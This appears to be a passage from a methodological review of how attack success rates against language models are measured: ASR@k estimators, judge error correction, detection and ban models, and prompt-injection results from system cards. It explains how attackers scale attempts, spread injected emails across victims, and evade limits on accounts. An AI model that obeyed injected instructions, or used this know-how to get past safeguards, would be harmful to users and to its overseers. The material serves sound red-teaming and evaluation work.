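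The probability that all k attempts succeed matters when one failed attempt makes the whole attack fail, for example when an agent must follow a malicious instruction at each of several steps. It is easily confused with the probability that the model resists all k attempts, which is 1 − ASR@k. With k = 10, the model resists every attempt of the broad attack 60 percent of the time, and the attack almost never succeeds ten times in a row.

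A request that succeeds with probability θ on each attempt needs 1/θ attempts on average, but the mean over many requests can be infinite. With the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from the previous section, half of the requests have succeeded by the 18th attempt, yet the mean number of attempts is infinite because some requests have a θ extremely close to zero. The median avoids this problem and can still be computed when some requests never succeed during the test, as long as at least half of all requests succeed.

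Cost is the only score in the table that accounts for differences in price between attempts. An attack that needs 1,000 attempts at one cent each costs $10 per request. An attack that takes $50 of computing to prepare and then works on the first attempt costs more for one request, but less for six or more if the attacker can reuse the preparation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that dividing a fixed amount of computing between improving the prompt and sampling more outputs raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, or matched the old rates with as little as a hundredth of the computing.

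### Calculating ASR@k from stored attempts

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at a request and c of them succeed. The obvious way to estimate ASR@k is to put the observed share c/n in place of θ, which gives the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. A better estimate is the chance that k of the n attempts, picked at random, would include at least one success:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}@k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

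The denominator counts the ways to pick k attempts from n, and the numerator counts the ways to pick only failures. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and k = 10, nearly everything cancels:

$$1-\frac{90\times 89}{100\times 99}=19.1\%$$

The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent.

The estimator with the binomial coefficients is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true value. Any k of the n independent attempts are also independent, so each selection of k attempts contains a success with probability ASR@k.

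The plug-in formula is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − θ)^k flattens as θ rises. A test that happens to find too few successes therefore lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky test raises it. If θ is exactly 0.02, the true ASR@10 is 18.3 percent, but the plug-in results of many 100-attempt tests would average 17.6 percent. (A test that finds exactly 2 successes gets the right answer from the plug-in formula, but only because its observed share happens to equal θ.)

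The two estimates differ more when k is closer to n. With the same 2 successes in 100 attempts, the unbiased estimate at k = 50 is 75.3 percent and the plug-in estimate is 63.6 percent. At k = 100, the unbiased estimate is 100 percent for any request with at least one success and 0 percent for any request with none. It is still right on average but gives little information about a single request, so a tester who wants to estimate ASR@100 should make more than 100 attempts per request or use many requests.

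The tester has to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. Adding up all the successes first would treat the requests as equally difficult. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, this would give an ASR@10 of 61.4 percent instead of the correct 40.7 percent.

The formula also assumes that the tester made all n attempts regardless of the results, but Hughes and colleagues stopped once a request had succeeded. For data like theirs, the tester can report the share of requests that succeeded within k attempts, as long as every unsuccessful request received at least k attempts.

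No such estimate is possible when k is larger than n. The plug-in formula still produces a number, but it gives 0 for any request without a success, however large k is. Feng and colleagues used it to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its predictions were never too high, and they were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points. Fitting a Beta distribution to the successes before making the prediction reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

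The Beta fit can also be turned round to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate τ. If α is the fitted exponent, the prediction is

$$k_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}@n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 0.4 and an ASR@100 of 73.6 percent, reaching 90 percent would take about 1,130 attempts per request. With α = 0.35, it would take about 1,600, so a modest error in α changes the estimate a lot. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed to reach 95 percent. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

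### What a success rate is meant to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are invalid whatever the sample size, because the two rates being compared describe different things. They explain this with a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the usual treatment. Those figures describe the people in the trial. Anyone who says that the new treatment is better is also making a claim about future patients, and so uses the figures to estimate two unknown survival rates in a larger population.

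An unknown quantity of this kind is called an estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the conclusion, no matter how many patients took part.

To define the estimand for an attack, Chouldechova and colleagues use what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion s, which gives the true verdict on whether an output is a failure of the model;
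- a distribution 𝒟 over the requests that attackers might make;
- conditions 𝒞, which cover what the attacker knows, has access to and can spend.

In practice, a test replaces s with a judge and 𝒟 with a finite list of requests. The tester also has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines the outcomes of separate attempts into one success or failure for each request. The test estimates the one-shot rate if each request gets one attempt, and ASR@k if a request counts as a success when at least one of its k attempts succeeds. Both rates are averaged over 𝒟.

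A comparison of two success rates is sound if it has both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand, which depends partly on the judge. A narrow confidence interval does not establish conceptual coherence, since a tester can measure the wrong quantity precisely.

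Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack, with a reported success rate of 89 percent, sampled eight outputs under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 outputs per request, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. The other attack, GCG, with a reported success rate of 31 percent, prepared a prompt for each request and sampled one output. If each output had only a 0.01 probability of failure, 392 outputs would include at least one failure about 98 percent of the time.

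The two percentages are consistent with either attack being stronger. If the 392 attempts were all alike, a success rate of 89 percent could come from a one-shot rate as low as 0.6 percent. If GCG's outputs were sampled at random, its one-shot rate of 31 percent could correspond to anything from 31 to nearly 100 percent after 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its preparation worked. Even then, the two attacks would not use equal computing power, because GCG also needs some to prepare its prompts.

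### Temperature and the number of samples

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 samples per setting and found that the one-shot success rate was fairly steady across settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 samples rose with temperature and with the number of tokens the decoder could choose from.

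Two requests are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose their failure probabilities are 0.40 and 0 at a low temperature, and 0.38 and 0.02 at a higher one. The one-shot rate is 20 percent at both temperatures. With 49 samples, the attack is practically certain to succeed on the first request at either temperature, but its chance of succeeding on the second rises from 0 to 63 percent. ASR@49 therefore rises from 50 to 81 percent.

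Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that combining more random decoding settings with many samples raised the success rate, and that the settings alone did not. This is a good reason not to describe the model as more vulnerable per attempt. Raising the temperature can still do harm, because an attacker who can raise it and sample 49 times gets more requests answered.

The same problem affects the baseline that new attacks have to beat. Chu and colleagues (2024) gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent each plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request at temperature 2.0, the baseline's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 83 percent. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88 percent on that model, and many of the others had scored below 60 percent. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 5-point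 difference means little, but an attack that scores below 60 percent with about 50 attempts is probably no better than repeating the plain request.

The 83 percent is not a reliable measure of how dangerous Llama 2 is either, because some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The list still works for comparing an attack with its baseline, since both are tested on the same requests, but it is a poor sample of the requests a safety team worries about.

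It is equally hard to conclude from such a list that a model is weaker on one kind of harm than another, because the requests in one category may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues would accept that comparison if the requests in each category came from actual use of the system. The result would then support a narrower claim about how often the model complies in practice, not about whether it is inherently weaker on one subject.

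### Picking the best of several attacks

A tester with several attacks has to choose an aggregation rule for them too. Write θ_{r,a} for the chance that attack a succeeds on request r. The tester can report the success rate of the single best attack, or the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds:

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[\theta_{r,a}\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_r\Big[1-\prod_a(1-\theta_{r,a})\Big]$$

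If three attacks each work on a different third of the requests, the first score is 33 percent and the second is 100 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both scores.

The first score can also be too high if the tester uses the same requests to choose the best attack and to compute the score. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 30 percent, and the tester tries each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the best attack will score about 39 percent by luck. Testing the chosen attack on fresh requests removes this bias.

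### What happens with unlimited attempts

As k grows, ASR@k approaches 100 percent for every request with θ above zero, and θ may be above zero for every request. With unlimited attempts, a model that fails half the time and one that fails once in a trillion attempts would therefore both score 100 percent. The rate of success on all k attempts has the opposite problem, since it approaches zero unless θ is 1.

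The problem already appears at numbers of attempts that people can test. After 1,000 attempts per request against Llama 3.1 8B, the three attacks that Feng and colleagues tested had success rates of 97.6, 98.7 and 100 percent according to one judge. The first two rates are close, but the first attack needed 484 attempts to reach a 95 percent success rate and the second needed 320. The one-attempt rate can also mislead. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was weaker at one attempt was ahead by the 15th, so neither a very small nor a very large k is a safe default.

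One answer is to set k by comparing the cost of an attempt with the value of a success. Suppose a success is worth as much to the attacker as 1,000 attempts cost, and θ follows Beta(0.4, 4) across requests. After j failures on a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.4/(4.4 + j), as the previous section showed. This falls below one in a thousand after 396 failures. An attacker who weighs cost against expected return would stop there, with a success rate of about 85 percent. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the stopping point would move to almost 4,000 failures, so a value of k that is realistic this year may be too small next year.

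Daily limits on attempts mainly delay a successful attack. With θ = 0.00001 and 1,000 attempts a day, an attacker has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on the first day and a 97 percent chance within a year.

Detection is different, because it can keep the chance of success below 100 percent permanently. Suppose every failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, and the attacker has one account. The chance q of succeeding before being banned satisfies

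$$q=\theta+(1-\theta)(1-d)\,q$$

because the attacker either succeeds at once or, after failing without a ban, is back at the start. Solving for q gives

$$q=\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)d}$$

With d = 0.05, an attacker willing to keep trying indefinitely succeeds 17 percent of the time if θ = 0.01 and 0.2 percent of the time if θ = 0.0001. The success rate at unlimited k would not distinguish these two models, because both score 100 percent.

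The number of accounts therefore effectively limits how many attempts an attacker can make. With ten accounts instead of one, the chance of success at θ = 0.01 rises from 17 to 84 percent, assuming the provider can't link the accounts. The calculation also assumes that d stays constant, but a provider may become more suspicious with each attempt. None of these limits applies to an open-weight model, which an attacker can run privately as many times as their hardware allows.

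An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Each recipient faces one attempt, so the one-shot rate describes their risk. But the attacker makes a thousand attempts and can expect one success if the one-shot rate is 0.1 percent.

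No single budget covers all these cases, so the most useful thing to publish is the curve of success rate against k, with k on a logarithmic scale and an uncertainty range around the curve. Readers can then find the value for the attacker they have in mind. If one model's curve is lower throughout the tested range, that model did better at every k tested. If the curves cross, any ranking has to come with the range of k where it holds.

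### Success rates in system cards

Developers now publish some of this information in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives success rates at three values of k on a prompt-injection benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan created the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers.

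| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate at all three values, so the ranking doesn't depend on k here. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent at k = 15, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent.

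The very low rates are based on few successes. The card reports five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the one-shot rate is roughly 0.02 to 0.16 percent. The whole interval is below the rate for Opus 5, but the second digit of Fable 5.1's score could easily change in another test.

The card also shows how test conditions affect what a test measures. In 23 percent of runs, a safety filter passed the task from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score is for the combined system, though the success rate was about the same either way. Anthropic excluded models that had been targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attackers had tailored their attempts to those models. It tested its own models without protections specific to prompt injection, but understands that other developers' models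 may have had additional safeguards. The comparison between Claude models is therefore better controlled than the comparison between companies.

A second test in the same card reports two aggregations of the same attempts. Gray Swan trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. These are the results with reasoning turned on and without the additional filters that look for prompt injections:

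| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected if all scenarios were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |

The last column is calculated from the first as 1 − (1 − θ)²⁰⁰. The actual numbers are much lower, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios. Fable 5.1 failed about 3.5 times as often per attempt as Opus 5, but after 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in only 15 percent more scenarios against it. The per-attempt difference matters more to a company that expects to catch an attacker quickly, and the difference after 200 attempts matters more to one that can't detect repeated attempts.

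The two tests also rank the models differently, with Fable 5.1 doing better than Opus 5 on the benchmark but worse against the trained attacker. The benchmark covers more than coding, but even in its coding scenarios the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3 percent at k = 15, compared with 9.26 percent for a single attempt by the trained attacker. The benchmark uses a fixed list of known attacks, while the trained attacker practised on the test scenarios. Anthropic warns that a fixed list can give a false sense of security. It also calls the test with the trained attacker deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection when they keep trying.

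Small counts can make the results look odd. For Sonnet 5 without reasoning, adding the filters appeared to raise the success rate from 0.15 to 0.20 percent and the number of affected scenarios from four to seven. The higher rate means about 16 successes in 8,000 attempts instead of about 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

Earlier cards used other values of k. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark. If every target had been equally difficult, the rate after 100 attempts would have been 99 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with the latter falling to 57.1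 percent with safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

These figures can't be compared across system cards to measure progress, because the attacks, scenarios and safeguards changed as well as the model. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

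OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. For indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads, the average failure rates were 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna.

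Those averages alone don't determine ASR@15. If Sol always failed in 3.77 percent of the test scenarios and never in the others, the rate after 15 attempts would still be 3.77 percent. If all scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, it would be 44 percent. The possible values for Terra and Luna overlap this range almost completely, so the ranking of the three at k = 15 is unknown.

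Publishing the numbers of attempts and successes for each scenario would settle this. Readers could then apply the unbiased estimator for any k up to the number of attempts, provided the attacker didn't learn from one attempt to the next. It would also reduce the need for new experiments. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new ones for their case studies because the stored data from earlier experiments were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

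## How far do errors by the judge distort the score?

A judge can flag an acceptable output as a failure or let a real failure pass. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

Let α be the true one-shot rate (unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution). A share α of the outputs are failures, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − α are acceptable, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected measured rate is therefore

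$$m=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If 1 percent of outputs are failures, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will flag 5.9 percent of outputs on average, and about 85 percent of those flags will be wrong. If 90 percent are failures, it will flag 81.5 percent on average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel only when the true failure rate is one third.

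Solving for α gives a correction:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It works only if the tester knows the judge's error rates on the outputs being scored, and those rates can differ between systems.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 percent of the outputs from each, yet it reports 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each result:

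$$0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60$$

$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46$$

The judge flags too many outputs from the first system, and misses more than it wrongly flags from the second. Correcting each score with that system's own error rates gives 50 percent for both. But a tester who measured the error rates on the first system and used them for both would calculate (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27 percent, for the second. This would widen the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

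In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in judges that grade exam answers. For the judge Mistral Large, TPR minus FPR on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. One comparison that used shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

Even the right error rates are only estimates. If the tester judges n outputs and gets the error rates from n₀ acceptable outputs and n₁ failures that people have labelled, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

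$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}+\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. For the first of the two systems above, 100 human labels of each kind leave a 95 percent margin of about 9 points either way, however large n is. For a judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the margin would be about 34 points, which makes the correction nearly useless.

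### Four judges, one set of outputs

Real judges differ enough for this to matter. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 outputs, each already labelled by three people. By majority vote of these labels, about 45 percent of the outputs were harmful. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench collection, trained for this job. The other three were small general-purpose language models given short instructions. The false positive rates and shares flagged in the table are derived from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

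| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% |

A paper could therefore report a success rate of 53 percent or 3 percent for the same outputs. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped the three language models.

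Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, where it lowers the rate from 53 percent to 44 percent. But this correction removes false alarms without adding back the failures the judge missed, so it lowers the Qwen2.5-7B figure from 8.4 percent to 7.9 percent when the figure should rise to 45 percent. Precision also depends on how common failures are. The classifier's precision was 83.5 percent on Gao's outputs, but with the same error rates and a true failure rate of 1 percent, it would be about 6 percent.

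Accuracy is a poor guide for a similar reason. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of labelled outputs. In one set, 73 of the 330 outputs were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78 percent accurate. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5 percent, yet more than a third of its flags were wrong. The best of the six, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each one. Its false positive rates were 5.8 and 3.9 percent, so in a hundred failed attempts it would be expected to flag about four to six as successes.

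### False alarms add up

Suppose a model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of its outputs, independently each time. With one attempt per request, the measured success rate is 0.5 percent. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx39\%$$

After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the judge wrongly marks at least one safe output as harmful is over 99 percent. At JADES's lower rate of 3.9 percent, that chance is 33 percent after ten safe outputs. This overstates the risk for ordinary refusals, which that set excluded and which are easier to judge than the outputs in it.

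In practice, the judge's errors are not independent, because a model's outputs for one request tend to be similar and a judge that misclassifies one may misclassify the next. In the extreme case, the judge flags every output for one request in 200 and none for the others. Its average false positive rate is still 0.5 percent, but the measured success rate stays at 0.5 percent however many attempts there are. Differences between requests slow the growth of false alarms just as they slow the growth of real successes. If the outputs for each request are independent draws, an average false positive rate of 0.5 percent can produce false alarms on at most 39 percent of requests after 100 attempts.

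Biroli's data fall between the two extremes. He hand-labelled 500 of the four million outputs from his test of Qwen2.5-3B. On the 20 requests that seemed hardest to break, his main judge flagged about 1.4 percent of the outputs. A second judge did not flag some of these, and of the 97 such outputs with a clear label, only 2 were harmful. At these rates, 10,000 attempts produce over a hundred false alarms per request. All 400 requests counted as broken under the main judge alone, but 39 remained unbroken when both judges had to agree.

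Such errors can make an attack look strong simply because it makes many attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for outputs that a first judge had flagged. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They advise testers to collect several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If a fifth of flags are right and the errors are independent, ten flagged outputs have an 89 percent chance of including at least one real failure. On requests like Biroli's hardest 20, where about 2 percent of the flags were right, the chance would be only 19 percent.

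*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on such outputs. These outputs were hard cases by design because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are close to guessing on everything a model writes.

The choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of attack. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 requests by repeating them unchanged. With one answer per request, none of three automated judges found a success, but with 100 answers per request they disagreed widely.

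| How the answers were judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The manual review relied on one author's subjective judgment, so the 42 percent figure is uncertain, but the review's results largely matched the language model's on which requests had succeeded. If the figure is roughly right, more than half of the rise under the refusal-phrase check was spurious and the rest was real.

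The same study tested eight attacks on three models. One attack ranked first under the refusal-phrase check, with 144 successes in 150 cases, but last under the language-model judge, with 4. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers reviewed merely restated the request. For another attack, the classifier counted no successes and the language-model judge counted 56, so the judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict.

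### Requiring every verdict to agree

To deal with judges whose verdicts on the same output vary, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a score called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a success only if all k verdicts agree that there was one. If r_j is 1 when the j-th verdict is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the score for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\prod_{j=1}^{k}r_j$$

The experiments covered four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. Going from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. When the judge's temperature was set to zero, the success rate stayed the same from one verdict to ten. For one attack, the success rate after ten verdicts was 32 percent at a judge temperature of 1 and 86 percent at temperature zero.

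The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The main tests appear to have used only ten prompts, with five runs of each attack, so one changed result moves the rate for that run by 10 percentage points. The confidence intervals in an appendix assume 1,000 prompts, which would make them much too narrow.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the score partly as a test of whether a prompt keeps working, but the flat curves imply that the judge rated the same output ten times. If each verdict had been about a freshly sampled output, some prompts would have succeeded on one output and failed on the next, and the success rate would have fallen as k grew even with a perfectly consistent judge. The falls of 12 to 24 points therefore measure how inconsistent the judges were, not how reliably the attacks worked.

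Judging the same output repeatedly can remove random false alarms but not consistent errors. Requiring the verdicts to be unanimous also discards some correct ones. If the judge recognizes a certain harmful output 95 percent of the time, ten verdicts will all flag it only about 60 percent of the time. A majority vote would nearly always classify that output correctly.

Requiring a prompt to succeed on all k fresh outputs is stricter still, even with a perfect judge. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, the probability that it does so in all ten outputs of a test is 10⁻²⁰. A developer who wants to know whether the model ever gives the dangerous answer would therefore miss a real failure.

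### Checking the judge

A careful evaluator has people label some of the outputs from the test itself. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models' safeguards by the research organization FAR.AI. They labelled 600 attempts, had two people label a fifth of them independently, and rechecked every case where the people and the automated judge disagreed. The judge's false positive rate was 2.3 percent, but it missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

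Those misses matter because an attack counts as "universal" on the leaderboard only if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the requests in one subject area. If the error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent on average. In biology, where the judge missed 33 percent of successes, even an attack that always worked would average about 67 percent. The testers nevertheless found ten universal attacks in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so the judge probably missed a smaller share of successes with some attacks than with others. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted successful attacks.

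The labelled sample has to include outputs that the judge passed. In Biroli's sample, 3 of 96 outputs that both judges had passed were harmful. The judges had passed 3.8 million outputs, so at that rate they would have missed about 119,000 failures, roughly four times as many as the real failures that either judge flagged. With only three cases, the missed share could be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. If it was 3 in 96, the true one-shot rate was about 3.7 percent, compared with the 4.4 percent that the main judge reported. The main judge's total was nearly right even though most of its flags were wrong, because false alarms and misses almost cancelled out. They would not cancel out in ASR@k, where one false alarm is enough to count a request as broken.

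A tester who labels different fractions of the flagged and passed outputs has to weight the results by each group's share of the whole test. Testers should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, because otherwise a difference in the judge's errors can look like a difference in safety. The judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold should stay fixed throughout a comparison. Temperature zero is a sensible default because it removes most of the randomness from the verdicts, and testers can find the consistent errors that remain by comparing the verdicts with human labels.

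For tests with many attempts, correcting the one-shot rate is not enough, because the growth of false alarms depends on whether they are concentrated on a few requests or spread across many. The safest method is for people to review the flagged outputs, as in Hughes and colleagues' tests, and to continue through each request's flagged outputs until they find a real failure or have read them all. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch failures the judge missed, so the result is a lower limit on the share of requests that the attack broke.

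## How can very rare failures be estimated from small tests?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw outputs and count the failures. A tester who finds c failures in n independent draws can calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability. At 95 percent confidence, its upper limit is the value of p at which c or fewer failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

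$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which at least as many failures as were observed would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For 10 failures in 10,000 draws, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

If there are no failures at all, the lower limit is zero and the tester can use the whole 5 percent for the upper limit. The chance of n safe outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

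$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests it for drug trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, since a count of zero doesn't prove that the drug can't cause it. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 100 observed failures, or 100 million draws if the probability is one in a million. If the judge has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, it would also flag about 15,000 safe outputs in three million, and someone would have to check them.

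Failures this rare still matter for a widely used model. At one failure per million prompts, a model that receives a billion prompts a day fails about 1,000 times a day. To avoid sampling on that scale, testers either extrapolate from milder results or deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

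A test prompt can produce a safe output and still have come close to failing. Jones and colleagues use the per-query failure probability p(x) to measure how close, and then forecast what will happen with many more prompts from the same source. They define three kinds of risk for n deployment prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which p(x) exceeds a threshold τ.
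- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one output, or 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)).

These can differ greatly for the same model. Compare two sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0.5:

| Risk | Every prompt has p = 0.001 | One prompt has p = 0.632, the rest have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001 | 0.632 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0 | 0.001 |
| Aggregate risk | 63.2% | 63.2% |

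All three depend on the largest values of p, which a small test is unlikely to include. Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues forecast Q(n) in four steps.

They begin by measuring p for each test prompt. They then convert each value to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. In the third step, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

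$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Finally, they extend the line to the point where S = 1/n and convert the score back to a probability:

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

Q(n) is the forecast of worst-query risk. The forecast of behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) = τ. The forecast of aggregate risk comes from simulating n prompts, with values of p drawn from the test results and from the extended line.

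Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Two points are enough to draw a line:

| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 | forecast |

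Between the two measured points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Because ψ follows a straight line, −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Without the second logarithm, p would keep rising a hundredfold at each step and reach 100 at one in a million, which is impossible for a probability.

Small errors in the measured points cause larger errors in the forecast the further it extrapolates. If the value at one in 1,000 were half or double the 10⁻⁴ in the table, the forecast at one in 100,000 would be 0.006 or 0.039 instead of 0.017.

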